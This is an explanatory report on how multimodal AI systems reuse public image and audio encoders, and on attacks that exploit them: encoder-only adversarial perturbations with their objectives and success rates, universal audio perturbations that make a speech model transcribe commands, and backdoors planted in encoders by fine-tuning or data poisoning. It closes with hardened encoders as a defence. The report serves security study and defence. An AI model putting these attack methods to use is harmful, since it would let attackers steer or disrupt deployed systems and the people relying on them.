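# Supply-chain risk from reusing public pre-trained encoders in multimodal AI systems

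## How public encoders are built into multimodal systems

A multimodal system is an AI system that takes in images or sound as well as text, such as a chat assistant that answers questions about a photograph or a voice assistant that responds directly to speech. Most such systems have three parts. An encoder, a trained network, turns the image or recording into a list of number vectors. A connector, a much smaller network, converts those vectors into a form that a language model can read. The language model then writes the answer. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) calls this the dominant way to build multimodal models, in which a developer joins an encoder and a language model that were trained separately. The encoder is often a file that anyone can download. Common choices are OpenAI's CLIP and Google's SigLIP for images and OpenAI's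 Whisper for speech.

Supply-chain risk comes from using parts made by others. In multimodal systems it concentrates in the encoder, because the language model receives only the encoder's output, not the original image or recording. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) write in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* that the encoder determines what visual information reaches the language model. A weakness in a popular encoder, or something hidden in it, can therefore reach many products from unrelated developers.

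### One image and one recording

LLaVA-1.5, an open system from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Microsoft Research, is a good example because its parts are simple and public. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from a CLIP encoder, a two-layer connector and an open language model called Vicuna. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) gives the encoder's full name as CLIP ViT-L/14@336px. The encoder takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts them into square patches 14 pixels wide, so each image becomes a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches.

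Each patch starts as 588 colour values (14 × 14 pixels, three colours each). The encoder passes all the patches through a stack of layers, each of which updates every patch's vector with information from the others, so a patch of brown fur ends up with a vector that reflects the dog around it. The output is 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, according to the description of LLaVA-1.5 in *X-LLaVA* (2024). Together, these vectors are the embedding of the image.

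The connector comes next. In the first LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, it was a single matrix W, and the whole step was one multiplication:

H = W · Z

where Z is the encoder's output and H is what the language model receives. LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network instead, which raised its scores. In the version that *X-LLaVA* describes, 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers go in and 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers come out. The language model uses the same width, 5,120, for text, which also reaches it as a row of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. The system places the image vectors in front of the vectors of the user's question, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes, and the language model processes the whole row as if the picture were a 576-word preface.

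An embedding can be larger than the image it came from. For example, an encoder can turn an image with about 339,000 colour values into an embedding of about 590,000 numbers. When a detail fails to reach the language model, it is therefore more likely that the encoder's training did not reward keeping it than that the embedding had no room for it.

Multimodal systems handle sound in a similar way. Whisper, a speech recogniser introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), has an encoder and a part that writes transcripts, and builders of multimodal systems keep the encoder. Whisper works on 30-second segments at 16,000 samples a second, so each segment is 480,000 numbers. A fixed calculation turns these into a spectrogram, a chart of the energy in each band of pitch over time, with one column every 10 milliseconds and 3,000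 columns in all. The encoder's first layers halve the number of columns, and its remaining layers produce 1,500 vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds of sound. In the largest Whisper, each vector has 1,280 numbers.

The French company Mistral attached Whisper's encoder to its own language models in *Voxtral* (2025). The encoder produces 50 vectors a second, so half an hour of speech would fill 90,000 positions in the language model's input. Mistral's connector therefore merges every four vectors into one, which reduces thirty seconds of sound to 375 vectors. Merging eight into one raised the word error rate by more than one percentage point on a French test, while merging four did little harm. Voxtral also keeps Whisper's fixed 30-second window, so it pads shorter recordings with silence and cuts longer ones into pieces.

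Some designs add extra routes from the encoder to the language model. Qwen3-VL, an image and video system from Alibaba, also takes vectors from three intermediate layers of its encoder and adds them inside the first three layers of the language model.

### Comparing two embeddings

Much of the research on encoders, for attack and for defence, depends on a measure of how alike two embeddings are. The usual one is cosine similarity. For two vectors a and b it is

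cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

that is, the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. The result lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way and score 1, although one is twice as long; (3, 4) and (4, −3) stand at right angles and score 0. An embedding usually contains hundreds of vectors, so researchers need a rule for combining them. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, compare two recordings moment by moment and average the scores, which is stricter than treating each recording as one long vector.

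A similarity threshold that suits one encoder may be misleading for another. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, compared one chosen image with 4,000 others and found an average similarity of 0.12 in one untampered CLIP encoder and 0.23 in another.

### How the encoders learn

CLIP is trained on images with captions. It maps images and text to vectors in a shared space, and training moves each image's vector closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other images' captions. According to Liu and Zhang, the training set contains more than 400 million pairs. SigLIP uses the same approach with a different loss function. These encoders work well with language models because their embeddings already reflect what people write about images.

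Other image encoders learn without any text. Masked-image training hides some patches of a picture and trains the network to reconstruct them from the rest, which requires learning how objects and scenes usually look. A third method alters a picture in two different ways, such as by cropping and recolouring it, and trains the network to give both copies nearly the same vector.

Speech encoders divide along a similar line. Whisper learned to transcribe speech from 680,000 hours of internet audio with accompanying text, 117,000 of them in 96 languages other than English. Three other public encoders, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, learned from recordings alone by predicting hidden stretches of sound. System builders can treat the four as nearly interchangeable. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) fitted each one into the same speech system and got word error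 rates between 2.5% (WavLM) and 5.5% (Whisper) on read English. They describe the common practice as "plug-and-play" and worry about it for that reason.

### Why developers reuse encoders and often freeze them

Developers reuse public encoders mostly because training new ones is expensive. Liu, Li and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on 1.2 million public examples in about a day, on one machine with eight graphics processors. They could do this because CLIP had already been trained on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs. Similarly, in audio, *Whisper-AuT* (2026) reports improving Whisper's encoder for music and other sounds at a fraction of the cost of training a new one.

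After attaching an encoder, a developer can continue training it or freeze it, which leaves its weights unchanged while the other parts are trained. LLaVA keeps its CLIP encoder frozen throughout, so the finished system contains the same encoder the developer started with. In LLaVA's first stage, only the connector is trained, on 558,000 captioned images. In the second, the connector and the language model are trained together on 665,000 examples of questions and instructions. Yang and colleagues used the same two stages to build 210 systems from 70 encoders and three language models, and froze every encoder throughout.

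Freezing an encoder saves computation, and Liu and Zhang add that many developers do it for fear of making the encoder worse. Unfreezing may also bring little benefit. Google's researchers kept the encoder frozen while training a language model on top of it, and *SigLIP 2* (2025) notes that this has "essentially no impact on quality". That remark applies to one training recipe, and other laboratories have found reasons to depart from it.

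Developers most often change a public image encoder because of image size. CLIP's public encoder accepts images of at most 336 by 336 pixels. Liu, Li and colleagues cut larger pictures into tiles and encoded each tile separately, so they did not have to change the encoder. To encode a picture of any shape in one piece, developers have to adjust the encoder's layers and train it further. This further training is called fine-tuning, and it can be limited to some of the layers. For example, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the upper 15 of WavLM's 24 layers and froze the lower nine.

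Developers also freeze encoders when they adapt a finished system. The video model in *AVID* (2026) starts from Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni and keeps its image and audio encoders frozen to preserve existing visual understanding.

Whether developers freeze or fine-tune a public encoder matters for security. A frozen encoder has the same weights as the public copy, so anyone who studies that copy is studying the exact component the product runs. Fine-tuning changes the weights by an amount that outsiders usually do not know.

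### Which systems reuse what

Among recent open systems, encoder reuse is more visible in vision than in audio. Alibaba's Qwen team starts from Google's published SigLIP 2 weights and trains them further (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Kuaishou, the Chinese video company, does the same with an earlier SigLIP model (*Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report*, 2025).

The Qwen team trains its own audio encoders. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder with about 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), trained from scratch on 20 million hours of audio. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) reports training on twice as many hours. Mistral first used Whisper, whose encoder uses sound from both before and after each moment and is therefore unsuitable for live transcription. For *Voxtral Realtime* (2026), Mistral trained a new encoder that uses only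 past sound. Google DeepMind uses Google's own encoders in Gemma 4 and freezes them (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026).

| System | Input | Where the encoder started | What happened to it | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | images, video | public SigLIP 2 weights | fine-tuned; frozen only while the connector first learned | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
| Keye-VL 1.5 | images | public SigLIP-400M weights | fine-tuned to accept images at their original size | *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* |
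| Voxtral | audio | public Whisper large-v3 | frozen for a first pass that trained only the connector | *Voxtral* |
| Voxtral Realtime | audio | random values | trained from scratch, 970 million parameters | *Voxtral Realtime* |
| Qwen3-Omni | audio | random values | trained from scratch on 20 million hours | *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | audio | random values | trained from scratch on 40 million hours | *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* |
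| Qwen3.5-Omni | images, video | the encoder of Qwen3.5, of the SigLIP 2 type | trained on images and video | *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* |
| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | images, audio | Google's own encoders, 150 and 305 million parameters | frozen | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| Gemma 4 26B and 31B | images | Google's own encoder, 550 million parameters | frozen | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| Gemma 4 12B | images, audio | no encoder | none | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |

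Two older open systems fit the pattern for vision. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) lists a SigLIP-style encoder in Gemma 3 and an InternViT-family encoder in InternVL3.5. A few open systems cannot show how common private training is across the industry, especially among closed products.

A privately trained encoder can also inherit problems from other models through its training data. The audio encoder of Qwen3.5-Omni was trained on transcripts generated by Qwen3-ASR, whose own encoder was trained on about 40 million hours of machine-labelled speech, according to the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026). An error or a planted pattern in those labels could reach the Qwen3.5-Omni encoder even though no outside weights were used. A private encoder also becomes public once the laboratory releases the model that contains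 it. *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) describes a recogniser for Saudi and Gulf Arabic built on the speech encoder from Google's Gemma 4 release, with all the encoder's weights frozen.

Encoder-free designs, which feed patches of pixels and slices of sound almost directly into the language model, are still uncommon. Small image-only examples date from 2023 and 2024. Harwath and colleagues count Gemma 4 12B and Thinking Machines' Inkling as the first large open models to handle text, images and audio this way. Gemma 4 12B replaces a 550-million-parameter image encoder with a single matrix of 35 million parameters. It scores 69.1 on MMMU Pro, a test of university-level questions about images, compared with 73.8 for the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which has an encoder.

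These models still encode their inputs. Harwath and colleagues gave Gemma 4 12B the same recordings alongside different texts and pictures. The internal representation of the sound barely changed through the first 12 of the model's 48 layers, much as if a separate encoder had produced it. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for images, though it finds that the model's output still depends strongly on the image positions up to layer 22. There is no separate encoder file for a developer to download or an attacker to replace, but anyone who builds on the whole model inherits its early layers.

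Where a separate encoder exists, it is usually a small part of the system. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026), a paper from the French defence company Thales, reports that the encoder accounts for 18% of all parameters in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 14% in Granite-Vision, 10% in Phi-3.5-Vision and 1.6% in FastVLM. The share falls as the language model grows. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model uses the same image encoder as the 3-billion one, but the encoder makes up only 0.9% of its parameters. In the audio model Voxtral, the encoder's 640 million parameters are about 14% of the small version and under 3% of the large one. To examine the encoder of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, an attacker therefore needs only enough hardware to run 670 million parameters.

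### Three kinds of attacker

The first attacker downloads the public encoder and, without changing it, uses it to calculate an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input that causes a model to make an error. The encoder is a long chain of smooth arithmetic operations, so the attacker can work out, for every pixel or sound sample, which direction of change would move the embedding towards that of another picture or recording. The attacker takes many small steps in those directions, limiting the total change to each value, to produce an input that looks or sounds nearly the same to a person but has a quite different embedding. A perturbation that works when added to many different inputs is called universal.

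Zini and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the image encoder. Ziv and colleagues assume the same access to the audio encoder, but none to the language model, its instructions or its safety training. They argue that this matches real deployments, where a company keeps its language model secret but uses Whisper as its encoder. Their own target, Qwen2-Audio, contains Whisper large-v3. An attack that relies only on the encoder does not change the developer's files, so inspecting them will not reveal it. However, the attacker must give the system an altered image or recording each time.

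The second attacker alters the model artifact, which is everything a developer downloads as "the model", including the weights, configuration, preprocessing and code. The aim is typically to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. People would notice some triggers, such as the 220-millisecond typewriter click that Fortier and colleagues used, but not others, such as the faint noise pattern that Liu and Zhang spread across the whole image.

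The attacker in Liu and Zhang's study has a clean copy of a public encoder and a collection of images, but knows nothing about the systems that will later use the encoder. The attacker fine-tunes the encoder to give any image containing a trigger the embedding of a chosen picture, while giving all other images the embeddings that the clean encoder would have given. Keeping those other embeddings the same prevents clean performance, how well the model does on ordinary inputs, from revealing the tampering. The trigger works on language models the attacker has never seen because they depend on the encoder for all visual information, so a model that has learned to describe embeddings will describe the chosen picture. Besides skill, the attacker needs a developer to download the altered copy instead of the original.

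The third attacker poisons the training data without handling the weights. The attacker plants doctored examples where the encoder's maker will collect them, and the maker then trains the encoder on them. This attack is less precise. When Liu and Zhang tried two existing poisoning methods on CLIP, the embeddings hardly moved towards the chosen image.

An attacker can also tamper with an encoder before its maker publishes it, by planting examples in the training data. Public encoders learn from material gathered across the internet, and there is too much of it for anyone to review in full. Radford and colleagues filtered Whisper's data by removing transcripts that looked machine-made, dropping recordings whose language did not match the text, and inspecting by hand the large sources where an early model made the most errors. Those steps target poor quality, so a planted example with a clean,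 plausible transcript could pass them all. The resulting encoder would be the maker's official release, so a developer could not detect the tampering by checking that the download matches it.

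## Weaknesses passed on by an encoder nobody has tampered with

A public encoder can expose a multimodal system to attack even when its maker trained it honestly and the developer downloaded the genuine file. The reason lies in the order of the parts. If f stands for the encoder, M for the connector and L for the language model, the system's answer to a question q about an image x is

answer = L( M( f(x) ), q )

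The image enters this formula only through f, so two images with the same embedding give the language model L the same input. The system therefore answers both in the same way, apart from the randomness in how language models choose words. Safety training of the language model cannot make the system treat the two images differently, because it changes only L.

An attacker can usually make two embeddings close but not equal, so the effect of an attack depends on how later steps change the remaining difference. In the first LLaVA, multiplying by the connector's matrix W changes the distance between two embeddings by a factor between σ_min and σ_max, the smallest and largest singular values of W. Because the factor is at most σ_max, close embeddings stay reasonably close. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that, if σ_min is above zero, any perturbation that changes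 the embedding also changes the language model's input. Neither limit covers the language model or the two-layer connector of LLaVA-1.5, so only experiments can show how much the answers change.

The bottleneck also limits an attacker to the effect of showing the system a different picture. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a tank so that the encoder gives it the embedding of an ambulance. People still see a tank, but the system responds as it would to the ambulance, including any refusal or warning the ambulance would have prompted.

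The argument is weaker for some designs. Qwen3-VL also gives its language model vectors from intermediate layers of the encoder, so two pictures have to match at those layers too. A system that runs a second encoder or a separate text reader on the original picture gives its language model information that did not pass through f.

### The encoder-only objective

An encoder-only attack searches for a perturbation δ that solves

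minimise over δ: D( f(x + δ), f(x_target) ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the input that people will see or hear, and x_target is the picture or recording whose effect the attacker wants. D measures the distance between two embeddings, for example as one minus their cosine similarity. The condition on the right caps the change to each pixel value or sound sample at ε, so that x + δ still resembles x. The attacker needs neither the language model nor its instructions, because the formula doesn't include M or L.

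An attacker who only wants a wrong answer can drop the target and maximise D( f(x + δ), f(x) ), the distance between the perturbed input's embedding and the original's. This untargeted attack is much easier than a targeted one because it can move the embedding in almost any direction, rather than to one particular place. To make a perturbation universal, the attacker looks for a single δ that works well on average across many different inputs.

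Papers use different scales for ε. Most use pixel values from 0 to 255, so a limit of 2/255 lets each colour value change by two steps. Zini and colleagues use values from 0 to 1, and their smallest limit, 0.05, is about 13/255.

An attack's effect also depends on which part of the embedding it moves. CLIP produces a vector for each patch of the image, which LLaVA uses, and one summary vector for the whole image, which classifiers use. Mei and colleagues tested attacks on both kinds of vector in LLaVA-1.5 using CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption agrees with captions that people wrote. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, LLaVA-1.5 scored 115.5 without an attack. Perturbations that moved the summary vector lowered this to 43.6, and perturbations of the same size that moved the patch vectors lowered it to 10.8. Mei and colleagues also derive a limit on how much of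 the effect reaches the patch vectors when an attack moves the summary vector. The limit is about 3/√n, where n is the number of patches, which is less than a fifth for 256 patches.

### Attacks on image encoders

Zini and colleagues tested targeted and untargeted versions of the attack on four open systems. They drew 1,000 random pairs of images from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and computed every perturbation for a system on that system's own encoder. Each system then described the altered image in one sentence. The researchers used a separate language model, Granite-4.0-micro, to check whether that sentence agreed with a description of the target image or, in the untargeted test, differed from a description of the original.

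| System | Targeted success, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.10 | Targeted, ε = 0.20 | Untargeted success, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

The targeted results are more convincing than the untargeted ones. Because the pairs are random, an attack may have to make a system describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp, which would seldom happen by accident. In the untargeted tests, the judge counts a success whenever the new sentence has a different main idea, object or action. A harmless change to a busy photograph could also have this effect by leading a system to describe a different part of it. Zini and colleagues report no test with ordinary noise of the same size, so such noise might account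 for an unknown share of the 93% to 99.8% success rate.

Phi-3.5-Vision gave a description that the judge counted as different in at least 93% of cases, but its description matched the attacker's target in only about 2%. The paper does not explain this gap. A high untargeted rate therefore does not indicate how easily an attacker can steer a system.

Leaving out the language model reduced the memory and time the attack needed. Memory use fell from about 35–38 gigabytes to 10–13 on the two systems that Zini and colleagues measured. On Qwen2.5-VL, an attack on the encoder alone took about 100 seconds, while an attack through the whole system ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

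Mei and colleagues used untargeted perturbations and measured the fall in benchmark scores, not the share of successful attacks. They computed the perturbations using the CLIP weights that OpenAI published, then tested them on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and on OpenFlamingo, another open system built on CLIP. With perturbations limited to 4/255, the average caption score on COCO fell from 104.8 to 5.8. Accuracy fell from 33.3% to 8.1% on questions about text in photographs (TextVQA) and from 66.2% to 36.3% on general questions about photographs (VQAv2).

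Question answering probably suffered less because a system can often guess an answer from the question alone. The study's attention scores, which measure how strongly each output word draws on each part of the input, fit this explanation. When LLaVA answered questions, the average score for the user's instruction was 0.47, compared with 0.35 when it wrote captions, and the score for the image was lower.

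An attacker would have gained little on captions from access to the language model. The strongest full-system attack in the comparison lowered LLaVA-1.5's captioning score to 3.1, and the encoder-only attack lowered it to 7.1 in about a fifth of the time.

### An attack on an audio encoder

Ziv and colleagues tested a universal, targeted attack on Qwen2-Audio. They generated speech for a command and used its embedding as the target. They then computed a single sound that, when added to other recordings, moves their embeddings towards that target. Because they compared the embeddings moment by moment, the added sound had to reproduce the whole command in order, not just its general character.

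They computed a separate sound for each of three commands, using recordings of people reading audiobooks, and tested the sounds on 1,000 recordings from each of three other sets: harder audiobook readings, telephone-style speech in American, British and Australian accents, and one-second recordings of single keywords. "Unlock the door" succeeded in an average of 92.6% of cases and "I will delete your data" in 91.5%. "Hey Qwen", a phrase for waking an assistant, averaged 72.8% and did worst on the one-second clips (61.0%), which leave little room for the added sound. Random noise with the same limit never produced a command in five draws. This control, which the image study lacks, rules out the possibility that any added noise would have the same effect.

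An attack counted as successful if the system's transcription matched the command, ignoring capital letters and punctuation. For the wake phrase, Ziv and colleagues also accepted near spellings such as "quinn". The experiment did not test whether an assistant would act on the command, for example by opening a door. That would depend on what the assistant has permission to do and on how it treats the same command from a real speaker. The tests also added the sound directly to the digital recording. An attacker outside the device would have to allow for distortion from the loudspeaker and the room.

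As with images, omitting the language model saved resources. The attack needed 7.8 gigabytes of memory, about half of what an attack on the full system used, and ran 3.7 times as fast.

### Whether the public copy is enough

The supply-chain risk depends on whether an attacker who has only the public encoder can attack a product built on it. Zini and colleagues write that an attacker could prepare images on an open model and use them against any system with the same architecture or encoder. They do not test this, since they attack each victim's own encoder and leave transfer between systems to future work. The distinction between sharing an architecture and sharing an encoder matters because two encoders with the same architecture can have quite different weights.

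The audio result is ambiguous in the same way. Ziv and colleagues do not say whether they used OpenAI's Whisper weights or Alibaba's. If Alibaba changed the weights and the attack used OpenAI's, the result would show that the attack transfers to a fine-tuned copy. If the attack used Alibaba's weights, it would show only that an encoder is vulnerable to someone who has its weights. Mei and colleagues started from the public file, but LLaVA keeps that encoder frozen, so their main result covers only the easiest case.

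A direct test would be to compute perturbations on SigLIP 2 as Google published it and apply them to Qwen3-VL, whose encoder Alibaba trained further. None of these studies includes this test. *Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) compares CLIP with versions that other researchers adapted to detailed tasks, such as labelling every pixel in an image, and calls this kind of transfer "open and underexplored".

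The closest evidence comes from hardened encoders, which are copies of CLIP fine-tuned on perturbed images to resist attacks. Mei and colleagues replaced LLaVA-1.5's original encoder with two of these, TeCoA and FARE. They also attacked three systems with other encoders. The table gives caption scores on COCO, where a low score means the attack succeeded.

| Perturbation computed on | LLaVA-1.5 with original CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 with TeCoA | LLaVA-1.5 with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
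|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no perturbation | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| original CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

The perturbation limit was 8/255 for the LLaVA columns and 16/255 for the other three systems. The unperturbed scores come from all the images, while the perturbed scores come from a sample of 500, so the small rise in the TeCoA column is not meaningful.

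Adversarial perturbations computed on the original CLIP severely degraded LLaVA's performance when it used that encoder, but had almost no effect when it used TeCoA or FARE, which are copies of CLIP fine-tuned to resist such attacks. An attack on a public encoder therefore does not always transfer to encoders fine-tuned from it. Attacks may transfer much better when the fine-tuning only adapts the encoder to larger images or new data.

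Attacks transferred unevenly from the original CLIP to the other systems. MiniGPT-4 lost 43% of its score, mPLUG-Owl2 6% and Qwen-VL 5%. Mei and colleagues claim strong transfer between models, but for mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL their figures support this only when the attacker starts from a hardened encoder. Their explanation is that an attack on an ordinary encoder can succeed by altering only faint details that have little effect on other encoders. A hardened encoder does not respond to those details, so the attack has to alter features that other encoders also use. Publishing a hardened encoder protects the systems that adopt it, but also gives attackers a better starting point against systems that don't.

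#### Different and closed encoders

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured how transfer weakens as encoders differ more. Its method concentrates the perturbation on the parts of a picture that match a caption, and a language model given the original picture judges whether the victim model's description still fits it. Perturbations computed on the type of CLIP encoder that LLaVA uses succeeded against LLaVA in 55.4% of cases. Success fell to 36.6% when they were computed on a smaller CLIP, 34.2% on SigLIP and 19.6% on DINOv2, which was trained without text. Perturbations computed on CLIP also worked against systems with other encoders, with success rates from 33.2% (Kimi-VL) to 41.2% (InternVL3).

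They attribute the weak transfer to different models relying on different image regions. For each model, they marked the most important fifth of the patches, then divided the number of patches marked for both models by the number marked for either. CLIP and LLaVA scored 0.112, no better than the 0.11 expected from two random selections, even though LLaVA contains a CLIP encoder. A map of the regions that match a caption overlapped more with LLaVA's patches, at 0.223, so the method targets those regions.

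Part of the method's lead over earlier attacks comes from a looser limit on how much it can change an image. Its limit, ε, applies to the average change across the image, so it can change important pixels by more than 8/255, while the earlier attacks must keep the change to every pixel below that. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same limit to every pixel, their attack succeeded on 48.8% of images for LLaVA and 31.2% for Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 46.0% and 31.4% for the best earlier attack.

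Zhang and colleagues report that LLaVA's error rate on questions about text in pictures is 64.2% under attack and 51.2% on unaltered pictures, so the attack accounts for only about 13 percentage points. The effect is much clearer on simple image classification, where the attack raises the error rate from 7.2% to 65.2%.

An attack built with a single CLIP encoder did poorly against closed systems, whose encoders are secret. Even with a perturbation limit of 16/255, its success rate on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached only about 20%. Using three CLIP encoders together, along with random variations of each picture, raised the success rate to 80.0% on GPT-4o, 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% on GPT-5.4. These rates again depend on an automated judge. Pairs of judges agreed in 84% to 98% of cases, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare the judges' decisions with people's. In a smaller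 test, GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed 61 of 100 perturbed chest X-rays. The paper gives no error rate for the original X-rays, and some of the four possible diagnoses are hard to tell apart even without perturbation.

An attacker can also use many public encoders to produce one universal perturbation. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used up to 64 CLIP-type encoders, concentrating at each step on those the perturbation had not yet fooled. They excluded the victim systems' own encoders, including any fine-tuned versions. With pixel changes limited to 12/255, the perturbation reduced the caption score on COCO by 64% for BLIP-2, 53% for OpenFlamingo, 30% for LLaVA and 29% for MiniGPT-4, compared with 19%, 34%, 9% and 12% for a perturbation computed on a single encoder. On image classification, most of the gain came from the first 16 encoders. Accuracy averaged over nine other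 encoders fell by 48% with one source encoder, 69% with 16 and 76% with 64.

Many of these patterns look like buildings mixed with meaningless lettering, but those produced from CLIP encoders trained on satellite pictures look like satellite pictures. This link to the training data suggests that companies may share a weakness even if each trains its own encoder, as long as they train on similar material from the internet. Huang and colleagues have also published a collection of patterns that developers can use to test their systems and attackers can use without computing their own.

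Steering another system towards a chosen description is harder than disrupting it. *Chain of Attack* (Xie, Bie and colleagues, 2024) used public models to build targeted attacks on LLaVA. Four earlier methods scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on the smaller LLaVA model, and the paper's own method scored 14.5%. Even 14.5% overstates its success, because an answer that was wrong but didn't match the target earned half a point. The same method scored 94.2% on UniDiffuser, an older image-and-text model, so results on one model are a poor guide to results on another. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher targeted success with a universal perturbation from one public CLIP model, reaching 80% in the best case on vision-language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

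Developers are safest assuming that anyone can disrupt a system that uses an unchanged public encoder. Fine-tuning the encoder may help, though nobody has directly measured how much, and only until the developer publishes the finished model, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-VL.

### Hardened encoders as replacements

The most direct remedy is to replace the encoder with one that resists perturbations. FARE, a method that Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes such a replacement without retraining the rest of the system. Its training objective is

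minimise over θ: the average over images x of [ the maximum over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of ‖ f_θ(x + δ) − f₀(x) ‖² ]

where f₀ is the original encoder, which stays frozen, and f_θ is the copy under training. The inner maximum is an attack: it finds the perturbation that moves the copy's embedding furthest from the original's embedding of the clean image. The outer minimum then adjusts the copy to undo that movement. Because the copy learns to reproduce the original's embeddings, the connector and the language model receive vectors of the kind they already know.

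TeCoA, an earlier method, trains the copy to match perturbed images to the right text labels. Its objective does not keep the embeddings close to their original values. In tests by Mei and colleagues, LLaVA's caption score on clean images fell about twice as much with TeCoA as with FARE.

In those tests, LLaVA with FARE scored 48.6 against a perturbation computed on FARE itself, but only 25.1 against one computed on TeCoA. Evaluating a hardened encoder only with attacks computed on its own weights can therefore make it look more robust than it is.

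Later methods try to keep more of the original encoder's abilities. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, point out that FARE penalises every change in the embedding equally, although some changes affect the match between a picture and a text far more than others. For a change Δr, this kind of penalty has the form ΔrᵀΔr. Their method, TRAG, instead uses ΔrᵀMΔr, where the matrix M gives more weight to some directions. They find these directions by making small changes to the numerical form of a text and recording how CLIP's text encoder responds.

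They then put several hardened encoders into LLaVA-1.5 without further training. The table shows scores on clean images and under a strong attack limited to 2/255. QT-AFT, another successor to FARE, adds detailed image captions to the training.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | COCO captions, clean | COCO, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
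| TeCoA | 101.9 | 40.4 | 24.5% | 13.3% | 65.6% | 40.9% |
| FARE | 115.7 | 70.1 | 32.4% | 20.9% | 67.9% | 50.7% |
| QT-AFT | 117.9 | 71.3 | 32.3% | 19.8% | 68.4% | 49.9% |
| TRAG | 116.2 | 73.5 | 32.7% | 21.0% | 69.3% | 51.1% |

The successors improve on FARE only slightly, and with 500 examples per test some of the differences may be chance. The comparison omits the original CLIP, but Mei and colleagues measured LLaVA-1.5 with that encoder at 115.5, 37.1% and 74.5% on the same three benchmarks, although on different samples. Against those figures, hardening the encoder against small perturbations does not appear to reduce the caption score, but it appears to reduce accuracy on each kind of question by about five percentage points. FARE's caption score is higher here than in Mei and colleagues' tests at least partly because their copy was trained against perturbations twice as large, which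 lowers clean performance more.

The loss of accuracy on unusual images can be larger than the average loss. Cui and colleagues tested a smaller CLIP encoder on 16 image-classification datasets. On average, the original correctly identified 65.6% of clean images and 0.35% of perturbed ones, while the TRAG version identified 59.6% and 35.1%. Clean accuracy fell from 43.7% to 22.8% on satellite photographs and from 83.5% to 62.8% on pictures of food. A developer whose users send something other than everyday photographs should therefore measure the loss on their own data. Hardening this encoder took only about four hours on two gaming graphics processors.

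Hardening protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. Huang and colleagues report that it fails against other kinds, such as a conspicuous patch in one part of the image. A ready-made hardened encoder is also a suitable replacement only in systems that kept the original encoder frozen. If a developer fine-tuned the encoder, the connector was trained on the changed embeddings, so the developer would have to harden the fine-tuned copy.

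There is less evidence for encoders other than CLIP. Cui and colleagues hardened a SigLIP encoder and tested how often it ranked a correct caption first for a COCO picture. Hardening raised this rate from 0.5% to 37.9% on attacked pictures and lowered it from 63.9% to 59.7% on clean ones. They did not test the encoder in a multimodal system. For audio, Ziv and colleagues recommend hardening and checks on incoming sound, but test neither.

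### Perception errors that need no attacker

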